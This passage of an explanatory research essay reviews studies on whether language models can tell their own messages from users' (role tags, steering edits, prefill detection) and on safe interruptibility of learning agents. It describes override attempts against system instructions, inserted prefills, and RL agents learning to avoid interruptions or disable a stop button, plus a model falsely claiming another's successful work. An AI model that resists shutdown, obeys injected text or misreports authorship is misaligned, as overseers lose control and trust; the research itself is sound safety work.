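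Other results suggest that formatting doesn't explain everything. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.8-27B still claimed 63% of its messages after the block was removed. When the researchers hid the extra tokens from gpt-oss-20b, its rate fell only from 77% to 61%. Both phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B had the index without any extra formatting, although neither recognised its messages. Gemma-4-31B, which also has no extra formatting, failed the main test, where the text opened the conversation, but recognised its messages when the text answered a user's request, as an assistant's message normally does. The main test may therefore underestimate some models.

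An agent's harness can therefore weaken the label without changing any role tags. With a model like Qwen3.8-27B, stripping old reasoning blocks from the history might also remove much of what marks a message as the model's own. Claude was not among the 25 models, so these results do not bear directly on Dwyer's cases.

### Editing the mark

A model could have the self-index and still answer the question about authorship in some other way. To find out whether the index causes the answer, Li and colleagues edited it while the model was running. At each layer, they identified the eight directions in which the hidden states differed most between the assistant and user versions of a text. They then replaced the values along those directions and left everything else alone:

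**x** ← **x** + (**y**B − **x**B)Bᵀ

Here **x** is a hidden state, **y** is the state of the same token under the other label, and the columns of B are the eight directions. **y**B − **x**B is the difference between the two states along these directions. Multiplying it by Bᵀ gives a list of numbers as long as **x**, which the edit adds to **x**.

If **x** comes from the assistant version and **y** from the user version, the edit removes the mark. In all seven combinations of model and reasoning mode that Li and colleagues edited, the rate of "you" then fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit adds the mark to a user's message, and it made the models claim user-tagged messages as their own. This effect varied more, closing 60% of the gap between the two labels in gpt-oss-20b but only 9% in GLM-5.3-Flash.

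Random edits of the same size changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 percentage points. The models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two numbers correctly at least 93% of the time, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

A model that can name the author of a message may still act on it incorrectly, so Li and colleagues added a guessing game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. The writer of one message says, in the first person, that they are the setter. If the message has the assistant label, the model should tell the user to go ahead and guess. If it has the user label, the model should guess. As with "Yes, delete them", the right action depends on who wrote the words, and the model has to work this out from the label without being asked about authorship.

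In a trial of eight games, gpt-oss-20b took the right role every time. In the full run, which had 100 games for each of two versions of the instructions, removing the mark from the model's own message made it act as the setter in 53 and 36 percentage points fewer games. Adding the mark to the user's message made it act as the setter in 56 and 72 points more. Removing the mark had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off, so that model must have had another way to work out its role.

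MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B failed the trial games. When the user announced themselves as the setter, both models usually acted as if the announcement were their own. An agent that made this mistake with a stop signal would treat the user's order as its own decision.

The main test used texts of 49 to 65 tokens in conversations of two or three messages. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant and user versions was as large in the last third of a text as in the first. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the mark lasts in an agent's context, where thousands of lines of command output may separate a message from the moment it matters. If Dwyer's readers are right that mix-ups become more common near the context limit, the test is most needed there.

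### What models learn in place of roles

Even if agent training does produce the self-index, training on more examples of roles may not make them reliable. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found that such training can teach a model something other than the roles. They studied the distinction between system instructions and user text, in a setting where the model should treat all user text as material to work on and never as an order.

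Researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 to give system instructions priority. In their test, the system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and a further sentence told it to ignore that restriction. A model that distinguishes roles should react differently depending on whether this sentence comes from the user or from the system. Before this training, the model refused in 100% of cases when the sentence came from the user and in 74% when it came from the system. Afterwards, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. The source of the sentence now made almost no difference, which suggests that the model had learned to react to the words. Tests that put the sentence only in the user message would not have shown this.

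For a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 2,300 ambiguous examples. In one example, the system message was an instruction to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The right response was to classify the question instead of answering it. The training examples contained no attempts to override the system's task, so the model couldn't learn to spot such attempts by their wording.

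Afterwards the model resisted 86–90% of the override attempts in two test sets but only 33% in two others. In one failure, the system had asked the model to check for a password, but the user asked it to check a sentence's grammar and it did that instead. Grammar checks resemble the tasks that had appeared as system instructions in training. When the researchers swapped the system's and the user's text in their validation examples, the model's output stayed largely the same, because it had learned to obey certain kinds of task regardless of who set them.

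Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the results to between 72% and 96% on all four sets, but the model then relied on another shortcut, which was how close the task was to the beginning. When Wang and colleagues put general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the system's actual task, the model's accuracy on a simple password test dropped from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same remarks after the task lowered accuracy much less. To check that distance alone was responsible, they inserted meaningless blank tokens in one test, and in another they changed only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. In both tests, the further the task was from the beginning, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

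So the model treated whatever text came first as authoritative. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because models are already good at recognizing the start of a text, whereas role tags rarely appear in pretraining data. The researchers could also reduce this shortcut by adding more examples, but they expect other shortcuts to appear. They prefer to strengthen the role signal on every token.

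Ye and colleagues found something similar in a model not trained for this experiment. The later a token came in a system message, the less it registered as system text, and inserting extra system tags made no difference. Both results concern system messages. If the same holds for user messages, an agent's user would have reason to worry, because a stop order almost always arrives late, after a long history of other text.

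A shortcut based on the type of request would also explain much about Dwyer's cases. In ordinary conversations, only users say "please deploy". A model that had learned this pattern would usually identify the speaker correctly, but it would mistake its own text for the user's if it wrote the phrase itself.

### Why gpt-oss-20b seems to do both

Two of these studies report seemingly opposite results for gpt-oss-20b. Li and colleagues found that it claimed as its own 78% of the messages under its own label and none of the others. Ye and colleagues found that its reasoning registered as reasoning just as strongly when placed under a user tag.

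The difference comes mostly from the texts. Li and colleagues' descriptions have no distinctive style, so the label is the only clue to their source. In the tomato conversation, style is also a clue, and a stronger one than the label. Ye and colleagues' probes confirm that the label affects the model's activations even when the words are identical, because otherwise the probes would have had nothing to learn.

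The label also has more influence in Ye and colleagues' results than the percentages suggest. In the 200 conversations, gpt-oss-20b's replies scored 96.8% for Assistantness under the correct tag, or odds of about 30 to 1, and 85.1% under a tool tag, or roughly 6 to 1. The false tag therefore cut the odds to about a fifth, though this is a rough calculation because the scores are averages over many tokens. The odds stayed well above even because the replies' style had made them so high to begin with.

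A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Suppose the odds that a system treats a text as its own start at 1 to 1. The system's label on the text multiplies those odds by 4, and the user's label divides them by 4. A style like the system's multiplies them by 20, and a style like a user's divides them by 20.

| How the text sounds | Under the model's own label | Under the user's label |
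|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| Like the model | 80 to 1 (99%) | 5 to 1 (83%) |
| Like a user | 1 to 5 (17%) | 1 to 80 (1%) |

Models attribute neutral text by its label, as in Li and colleagues' test. When label and style disagree, they go by style, as in Ye and colleagues' test. If the fault in Dwyer's first case lay in the model, "Please deploy" belongs at the bottom left, because it carried the assistant's label but sounded like a user, and the model attributed it to the user. If the fault lay in the harness, the sentence belongs at the bottom right, where both label and style point to the user, and no improvement in the model's handling of labels would have helped.

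The studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues examined hidden states in the middle layers as the model read the text, while Li and colleagues let gpt-oss-20b reason about an explicit question before answering. A model might represent a sentence as the user's while reading it and still name the right author after reasoning about the question. Asking Li and colleagues' question about Ye and colleagues' mislabelled conversations would test this directly. Dwyer did ask his agent, and it answered wrongly, but without the tags nobody can tell whether it had misread the label or read it correctly.

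The conflict between label and style can also make the agent miss a real order. Suppose the agent's plan contains the line "Pause the deletion and verify the backups first", and the user copies it into a message because they want it done immediately. The message carries the user's label but is written in the agent's style. In the illustration, the agent would treat it as its own with a probability of 83%, and might decide to verify the backups later.

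## Can language models recognise text they generated?

A role tag shows which author the harness assigned to a piece of text. Even without the tag, a model might recognise its own writing, for instance in a notes file it reopens, or notice that somebody else wrote part of its turn. It could judge whether the text resembles its usual writing, or check the text against some trace of having produced it. Only the second method would distinguish its own words from a good imitation or from the output of another copy of the same model.

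### Recognising a style

*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an early test by Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who had language models write summaries and then tested whether they recognised their own. Several could without any training for the task, including the small Llama2-7b-chat. Ackerman and Panickssery later found that Llama3-8b-Instruct recognised its own text across a range of tasks, while the base model did poorly. They also found a direction in the model's hidden states that controlled its answer, and they could edit the states along that direction to make the model label almost any text as its own or as someone else's.

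*AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a typical version of the test. The model continues the first 128 characters of a human text, then has to tell its continuation from the human's. Random guessing would score 50%. The benchmark's documentation calls this "amnesic authorship attribution", because the model has no memory of writing the text and has to rely on regularities in how it writes.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) found much weaker self-recognition. When asked whether a text was theirs, most models scored below a baseline of 90% accuracy. They rarely identified any text as their own, and they did worse on longer texts, which should have contained more clues. When asked which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance.

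The results probably disagree partly because some comparisons are harder than others, since an assistant's prose differs more from a person's than from that of nine other assistants. A model that almost never answers "yes" will also fail such a test, even if its internal activity changes when it reads its own text, so later researchers looked for a change that doesn't depend on the model's answer.

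### Text the model finds easy to continue

A token's surprise, S, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Entropy is the surprise the model should expect on average before it sees the token:

H = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over all possible tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats, and if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06 nats. Low entropy means that the model is nearly certain what comes next.

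Asvin G. and Lindsey report that the output entropy of post-trained models is 3 to 4 times lower on text the model itself sampled in the present interaction (on-policy text) than on other text. With Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. An entropy of 1.74 nats corresponds to a choice among about six equally likely tokens.

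Chat replies and web pages differ in much more than their author, so the two researchers also had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" Each model then read all five sets of answers, and every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. One model writing more predictable prose can't explain this result, because all five would then have had the lowest entropy on that model's answers. The pattern also held when the researchers told all the models to write as pirates or as scientists. The base version of Llama did not have lower entropy on its post-trained version's text than on other models' text.

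The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The result for the smallest models in this comparison is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which gives a factor of 3 to 4 for all size classes.

The effect also depends on training. The base version of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, didn't show it. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, entropy was lower on the model's own text only if the text was in the assistant's turn. Under a user tag, or with no tags, its own text gave higher entropy than other models' text. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the effect appeared in all three formats. A final stage that rewards answers a program can check widened the entropy gap. Supervised fine-tuning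 and direct preference optimisation don't use text the model has just sampled, so a model can come to react to its own output without being trained on it.

### How surprise lowers entropy

To find out where the effect comes from, Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added a single token and measured how much the entropy of the next prediction changed. They swept the added token from the most expected to the very unexpected. The changes roughly followed a straight line:

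(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the token's surprise. The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than expected under the model's predictions. The slope a was similar in all settings, but β was strongly negative in a chat and close to zero outside it.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a is 0.5, β is −0.3 and H is 1 nat. When a model samples its own tokens in the ordinary way, their average surprise equals the entropy, so S is 1, the first term is zero and the entropy falls by 30%. If another author's tokens have an average surprise of 1.6 nats, the first term is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which cancels β, and the entropy doesn't change. In a chat, the model therefore becomes more certain when text is no more surprising than expected, which is true of its own text on average.

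The hidden states contain a direction that measures surprise, and when the researchers shifted the states along it, output entropy rose or fell accordingly. Shifting them along the corresponding direction for entropy had almost no effect. So the model carries a signal of how unexpected its input is, which resembles the remainder in an echo canceller. But the model computes this signal by comparing the input with what it would have predicted, and it has no record of what it emitted.

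Surprise is a poor guide to who issued an order. If an agent asks "Shall I continue?" and the user types "yes", the reply is highly predictable, so surprise alone would give the agent no reason to think that someone else had written it. The experiments also measured only how certain the models were about the next token, so they don't show that a model uses surprise to decide whose instructions to follow.

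### "Something I could have produced"

Memorised texts can test whether a model recognises its own writing only by how predictable it is. A model that has memorised the Declaration of Independence can predict every word of it, so if it judged authorship by predictability alone, it would identify the text as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct about 30 each of its own one-sentence news summaries, memorised texts and human-written texts, and asked whether it had written them. The model gave its own summaries a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 of being its own, and the other two kinds a probability near zero.

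But it was about as confident that it had written summaries that came from the base version of Llama. G. suggests that the model recognises such text as something it could have produced. An agent needs to know whether it actually wrote the text. A subagent or a colleague's agent may run on the same model, and if each leaves a sentence in a shared notes file, a test of style can't distinguish them.

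The model's judgement also depends on the character it is playing. G. had Llama write summaries as 22 characters. In its ordinary role, Llama claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. As a pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. In the most distinctive roles, its answers best matched a comparison of its uncertainty about the text in that role with its uncertainty as the ordinary assistant. This resembles a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable a text is if one author wrote it than if another did.

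In any such test, evidence accumulates token by token, and orders to an agent are short. Suppose, for illustration, that each token of a model's own text adds on average 0.1 nats of evidence that the model wrote it, and that the odds start at 1 to 1. "Stop, leave the files alone" has about six tokens, which give 0.6 nats and odds of e^0.6, or 1.8 to 1. A report of 100 tokens gives 10 nats and odds of about 22,000 to 1. The test would need around 46 tokens to reach the 99% that an approval required in the earlier example, and people's approvals are usually much shorter than that.

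### Checking the words against an intention

A model could recognise its own text better than by style alone if it kept a trace of what it was about to say. Asvin G. and Lindsey found signs that post-trained models settle on a topic before they write the first word. They asked Llama 50 times to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and did the same for seven other subjects. The post-trained model repeatedly chose the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied more. When the researchers started the answer with a different topic, such as "Haggis is", the post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the user had asked about haggis, while the base model's was lower.

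Text that someone else places in the model's turn is called a prefill, and the model could also report it. The instructions told it that there was a 50% chance of a prefill, and that after answering it should give a verdict. To find out what the verdict depends on, the two researchers altered the model's stored calculations. When a transformer reads a token, each layer computes a key and a value for it. Later tokens use the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and then take in their values. The software keeps both in a store, so a researcher can replace the entries for one part of the context and leave the rest as it was. The experiment went as follows:

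1. The user asks the model to think of a food, and the researchers begin its answer with "Haggis is".
2. The model completes the answer. Left alone, it would now report a prefill. Across the five subjects used here, the probability of that verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99.
3. In a separate run, the researchers give the model the request "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", which has the same number of tokens, and save the keys and values.
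4. Back in the first run, they overwrite the entries for the user's request with the saved ones. They don't touch the entries for the answer.
5. The model gives its verdict. The probability that it reports a prefill is now below 0.01 in four subjects and 0.16 in the fifth.

The opposite swap produced false alarms. The model chose a food freely and, without the swap, would have correctly answered that nobody had prefilled its response. When the researchers swapped in the entries from the haggis request, it reported a prefill that had never happened. The swap had this effect in all eight subjects, though not at every moment the researchers tried it.

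The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the answer was finished, just before the model began to examine it. So the model makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict, rather than keeping a running judgement from the first word. The comparison doesn't depend on surprise either. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap that lay along the internal measures of surprise and entropy, the verdict didn't change, and the remaining part reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore become less certain in response to a foreign passage and still fail to report it, or report it through a mechanism unrelated to that reaction.

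Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention it stored while reading the request. A simpler explanation that also fits is that the model may only be checking whether the answer fits the question. The haggis request contains the word "haggis", so the swap changes what the user appears to have asked. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the intention without changing the question.

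### Accepting a word as one's own

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell their own words from words inserted into their replies. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually apologised and called it an accident.

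Lindsey then recorded the hidden states with which the model prepares to talk about bread, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the hidden states over the tokens of the sentence before the reply. That sentence still did not mention bread. The model now more often said that it had meant the word, and even invented a reason why bread had come to mind. As a control, Lindsey inserted a different word to check that the effect depended on the match and not just on the disturbance. Inserting "bread" after the reply, on the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the inserted word had overwritten it.

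These results suggest that the model uses its own earlier state to determine whether it produced a word, much as an animal would use an efference copy. They also show that this check can fail when that state is wrong, because a model with the wrong earlier state identified a word someone else had chosen as its own. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, but Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable and dependent on context.

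The trace exists in the model's calculations over the earlier tokens, so an agent can use it only while those tokens remain in the context. Once a harness replaces the early part of a session with a summary, the model has no trace of what it meant to write there. A notes file from an earlier session never had such a trace in the current context.

### How often models notice a prefill

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight models notice prefills in a less artificial exchange. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and asked each model every question in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text favouring the other option, either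 in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn, and asked the model whether all of its previous content was its own.

In the main test, the model had also written the inserted text, in a separate request that told it which side to take. A correct "not me" therefore meant "I didn't write this in this conversation", which is harder to judge than whether another model wrote it. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5. The third column comes from a repeat of the test in which the model first saw five of its ordinary answers and imitated them. The last column comes from tests in which Opus explained its verdict and another model sorted the explanations.

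| Place of the inserted text | Noticed | Noticed when it imitated Opus's usual answers | Cue Opus cited most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% | Odd structure (97%) |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 0% | Unfamiliar voice (77%) |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 0% | Unfamiliar voice (69%) |

Opus never disowned text it had produced in the conversation, so its answer of "not me" was reliable. But it missed 91% of foreign turns, so an answer of "me" was almost no evidence that it had written the text. If half of all earlier turns were foreign, that answer would lower the probability that a given turn was foreign only from 50% to 48%. An agent reviewing its earlier messages is in the situation shown in the table's last row.

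The third column shows that detection depends heavily on style. Opus detected almost none of the inserted text once it sounded like Opus's ordinary answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of insertions in its reasoning at first, but only 4% once they imitated its own style. Having a different model reword the text multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus and 5.7 for Sonnet. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, hardly ever detected an insertion in the main test, but Gemma detected 96% of them after the researchers rewrote the texts in babyish internet slang.

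Opus did much better with more help. The scores here average the share of foreign texts a model correctly rejects and the share of its own texts it correctly accepts, so guessing gives 50%. On inserted reasoning, Opus's score rose from 72% to 96% when it could think before answering. On complete earlier turns, it rose from near chance to about 70%, either with time to think or with a description of how prefills work and what to look for. However, Opus detected inserted reasoning mainly by the thinking tag in front of it. Text can't be inserted into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Opus, so Wang and colleagues put it in the visible answer after a thinking tag, which Opus seldom writes in reply to a casual question.

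### Noticing without resisting

The same experiment measured whether the models went along with the inserted text or returned to their usual preference. Noticing the insertion was almost unrelated to resisting it, with a correlation of 0.08 across all models and conditions. In 28% of cases where the inserted text opened Opus's answer, Opus said it had not written the text but still argued for the inserted position. In 28% of cases where the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, Opus returned to its own preference but said it had written everything.

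All eight models were far more likely to resist text that went against their usual preference, whereas the author's style made little difference. The effect was clearest on questions of ethics and AI behaviour. With inserted reasoning, Opus resisted in 87% of these cases, compared with 49% for the harmless questions, but its attribution score fell from 67% to 53%. It tended to treat the foreign text as its own mistake. In one case it contradicted an inserted claim that waking a niece for school is immoral, and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

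An agent that abandons a foreign instruction may be reacting only to its content, without recognising that the instruction is foreign. In that case, it would abandon the same instruction just as readily if it came from a real user.

### Claiming the work that succeeded

Wang and colleagues also tested longer material. They had six models work on 50 real programming problems, then showed each model finished sessions by itself and by others and asked whose they were. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on these sessions with the basic wording of the question, but only 52% on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 did better on chats (74%) than on programming (41%). The wording mattered as much as the material. Opus 4.6 scored 54% on programming with the basic question and 86% when the question explained prefills in detail.

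Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had solved the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful session that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all sessions, including most of its own successful ones.

A bias towards attributing successful work to itself would distort what an agent learns from corrections. If a user replaces the agent's faulty fix with a better one and the tests pass, the agent may count the user's fix as its own and learn nothing about the user's judgement.

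Opus 4.5 also used hidden tags that the program for reloading saved sessions had accidentally added to some of GPT-5.2's messages. It cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed its answers on chats by 24 percentage points. Such traces are real clues to a message's source, but they are specific to the harness and may disappear with its next update.

### When nobody asks

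In all these tests, researchers asked the model about authorship. Wang and colleagues also took 198 conversations, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and gave them to 14 models. None of the models had written the original turns, so this tested whether they could spot a change of author. When asked to rate how suspicious the turn was, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn above an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini did so only 36% of the time. When the models only had to continue the conversation, each mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases.

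Although Opus 4.6 was the best at noticing that something was wrong, it was also poor at finding the foreign sentences within the turn, with an F1 score of 0.12. An agent needs this finer judgement to tell who wrote a single "stop" or "yes".

None of the experiments tests self-recognition where an agent most needs it, in a long run where its own text, tool output and human signals alternate. Asvin G. and Lindsey say that they don't know how the effect on entropy behaves when a model's own text and outside text are interleaved so closely, and that their models were well behind the best of the time. The programming sessions contained a lot of tool output, but the models had to attribute all the assistant messages as a group, and no human orders appeared among them. The newest models in any of these tests were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

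The tests also mostly use text in the assistant's turn, where the model has to notice that the label is wrong. An agent that reopens a notes file and finds "Stop, leave the files alone" has the opposite task of recognising its own words under a tool tag. The nearest evidence is the OLMo-3 result, in which the model's entropy dropped for its own text outside the assistant's turn only after the second stage of post-training. That experiment used whole answers to general questions, but the sentence in the notes has six tokens.

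## Should a learning agent be able to see that it was overridden?

The models in those tests had finished their training, but an agent that is still learning also learns from every override. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to get more. If people keep stopping it shortly before it would have received a reward, it may learn to avoid the places where they stop it, or to disable the stop button. One remedy is to hide the override, so that the agent learns as if it had chosen the forced action itself. The other is to signal the override, so that the agent or its training program can treat that experience differently.

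### The robot that stays indoors

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong argued for hiding overrides from a learning agent, using the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down outdoors and bring it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside and gives the robot more reason to stay in and sort. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns have changed its task.

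Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct. On that assumption, the agent has nothing to learn from an override about what it should do, and it should learn as if no one would ever interrupt it again. They therefore leave its observations and rewards unchanged and temporarily replace its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It then looks as if the agent "decides" on its own to behave differently. The design deliberately causes misattribution, because a human's choice appears in the agent's experience as the agent's own.

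Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(h) indicates whether the agent should be interrupted after the history h. It could be 1 when an operator has pressed the button and 0 otherwise.
- θ is the probability that the agent gives way when I(h) is 1.
- π_INT is the interruption policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a is

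INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

Suppose the agent's own policy is certain to delete a file, the interruption policy is to halt, and θ is 0.9. After someone presses the button, the agent halts with probability 0.9 and deletes the file with probability 0.1.

The definition of safe interruptibility concerns what the agent has learned after many such episodes. Let h_t be the history up to step t, including all the forced actions. V*(h_t) is the reward that the best possible policy could expect from then on if nobody interrupted it again, and V^π(h_t) is what the agent's own policy could expect. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some sequence of θ rises to 1 while

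V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0

A robot that had learned to stay indoors would fail this test because it would keep sorting boxes after the rain had stopped for good. A robot that had learned to seek interruptions would also fail.

### One interrupted step under three rules

Whether an agent meets the definition depends on a detail of how it learns. Many simple agents keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the agent updates the entry:

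Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ N]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and N is the estimated value of what comes next. Three algorithms differ only in N:

- **Q-learning** uses the highest entry for s′, whatever the agent does there.
- **Sarsa** uses the entry for the action that the agent actually takes in s′.
- **Safe Sarsa**, Orseau and Armstrong's variant, uses the entry for an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption forces a different one.

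Orseau and Armstrong give a small example that shows the difference. In state 1, action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent in state 1. In state 2, a earns 1 and b earns 0. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take b. With γ = 0.5, an agent that always takes a and is never interrupted earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

Suppose the agent has already learned the correct values for a world without interruptions. These are 2 for a and 1.9 for b in state 1, and 2 for a and 1 for b in state 2. The learning rate is 0.5. The agent takes a in state 1, earns 1 and arrives in state 2, where an interruption forces b. The update to the value of a in state 1 is then:

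| Rule | N | r + γN | New value of a in state 1 | Preferred action in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 2 | 2 | a |
| Sarsa | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | b |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 2 | 2 | a |

The Safe Sarsa row assumes that the agent's own policy would have chosen action a. After one interruption, the Sarsa agent prefers to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

Sarsa is right about the rewards. If interruptions hit at least half of the visits to state 2, always taking a is worth at most 1.75, whereas staying in state 1 is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Sarsa learns the value of the policy the agent follows, interruptions included, and that policy earns more by avoiding them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa end up with the values for the uninterrupted world, provided the environment is finite, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it keeps trying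 every action.

### The right action in the record

The forced step also produces an update. The agent took b in state 2 and earned 0, so the program updates the entry for b, which stays at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 2) = 1. If the program instead records a, the action the agent had proposed, the value of a in state 2 falls from 2 to 1.5. The next time the agent takes a in state 1, even Q-learning lowers its entry for a in state 1 to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 1.875, which is below the 1.9 for b, so it too has learned to avoid interruptions.

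In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in practice. Their Q-learning agent ignored interruptions only after they changed its code to learn from the action taken ("up") instead of the one it had proposed ("left").

Hiding an override therefore means concealing who chose the action while accurately recording what the action was. A coding harness fails to do this if a person edits the agent's command and the history shows the original command next to the edited command's result, because the record then misstates which command produced that result.

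### A button that sometimes fails

When overrides are hidden, an agent that is always interrupted in some situation never finds out what its own choice would have led to there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some button presses fail, particularly early on. In one schedule that works, a press succeeds with probability θ_t = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c′ lies between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but gives the agent less chance to explore. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

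Few operators would accept a stop button like this on a dangerous machine. They could instead train the agent without interruptions, stop the learning, and then add the button. Orseau and Armstrong point out that this is easy and that the difficulty arises only for agents that keep learning while in use.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) also objects to the slow schedule and proposes a different way to hide the interruption. When someone presses the button, the agent moves into a simulation where it seems to keep acting and earning rewards, while a human controls the real machine. This could work for a robot in a simple grid. But an agent that administers a company's servers would need a simulation of both the servers and their users.

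### Ten years of the off switch

Leike and colleagues turned the problem into a test that researchers still use. An agent in a small grid has to reach a goal through a narrow corridor. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the agent there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a detour. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42, while the detour takes 12 and scores 38.

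Episodes in the original last up to 100 steps, so an agent frozen in the corridor ends up with −100. The direct route therefore earns (42 − 100) / 2 = −29 on average, and an agent that only maximises reward should press the button. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that leaves the button alone, so their safety score counts only the episodes without an interruption, where the direct route does better.

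Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards actions that brought more reward, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, didn't. They attributed the difference to A2C being on-policy and Rainbow off-policy. On-policy algorithms such as A2C and Sarsa learn about the policy they are following, whereas off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another.

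### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't predict which agents adapt to overrides. They extended the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states. Their modified-action version adds one function:

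P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing modifies the agent's actions, it equals π(a | s). Because it depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before deciding what to allow in s. It can also represent a worn-out motor that carries out the wrong movement.

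Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning, described above, with three other algorithms. "Virtual Sarsa" calculates N from an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, while "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that was executed. An evolution strategy tries variations of whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward. They proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without modifications if the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action. Virtual Sarsa ignores the modification even though it is on-policy, so whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on which next action it uses in the update.

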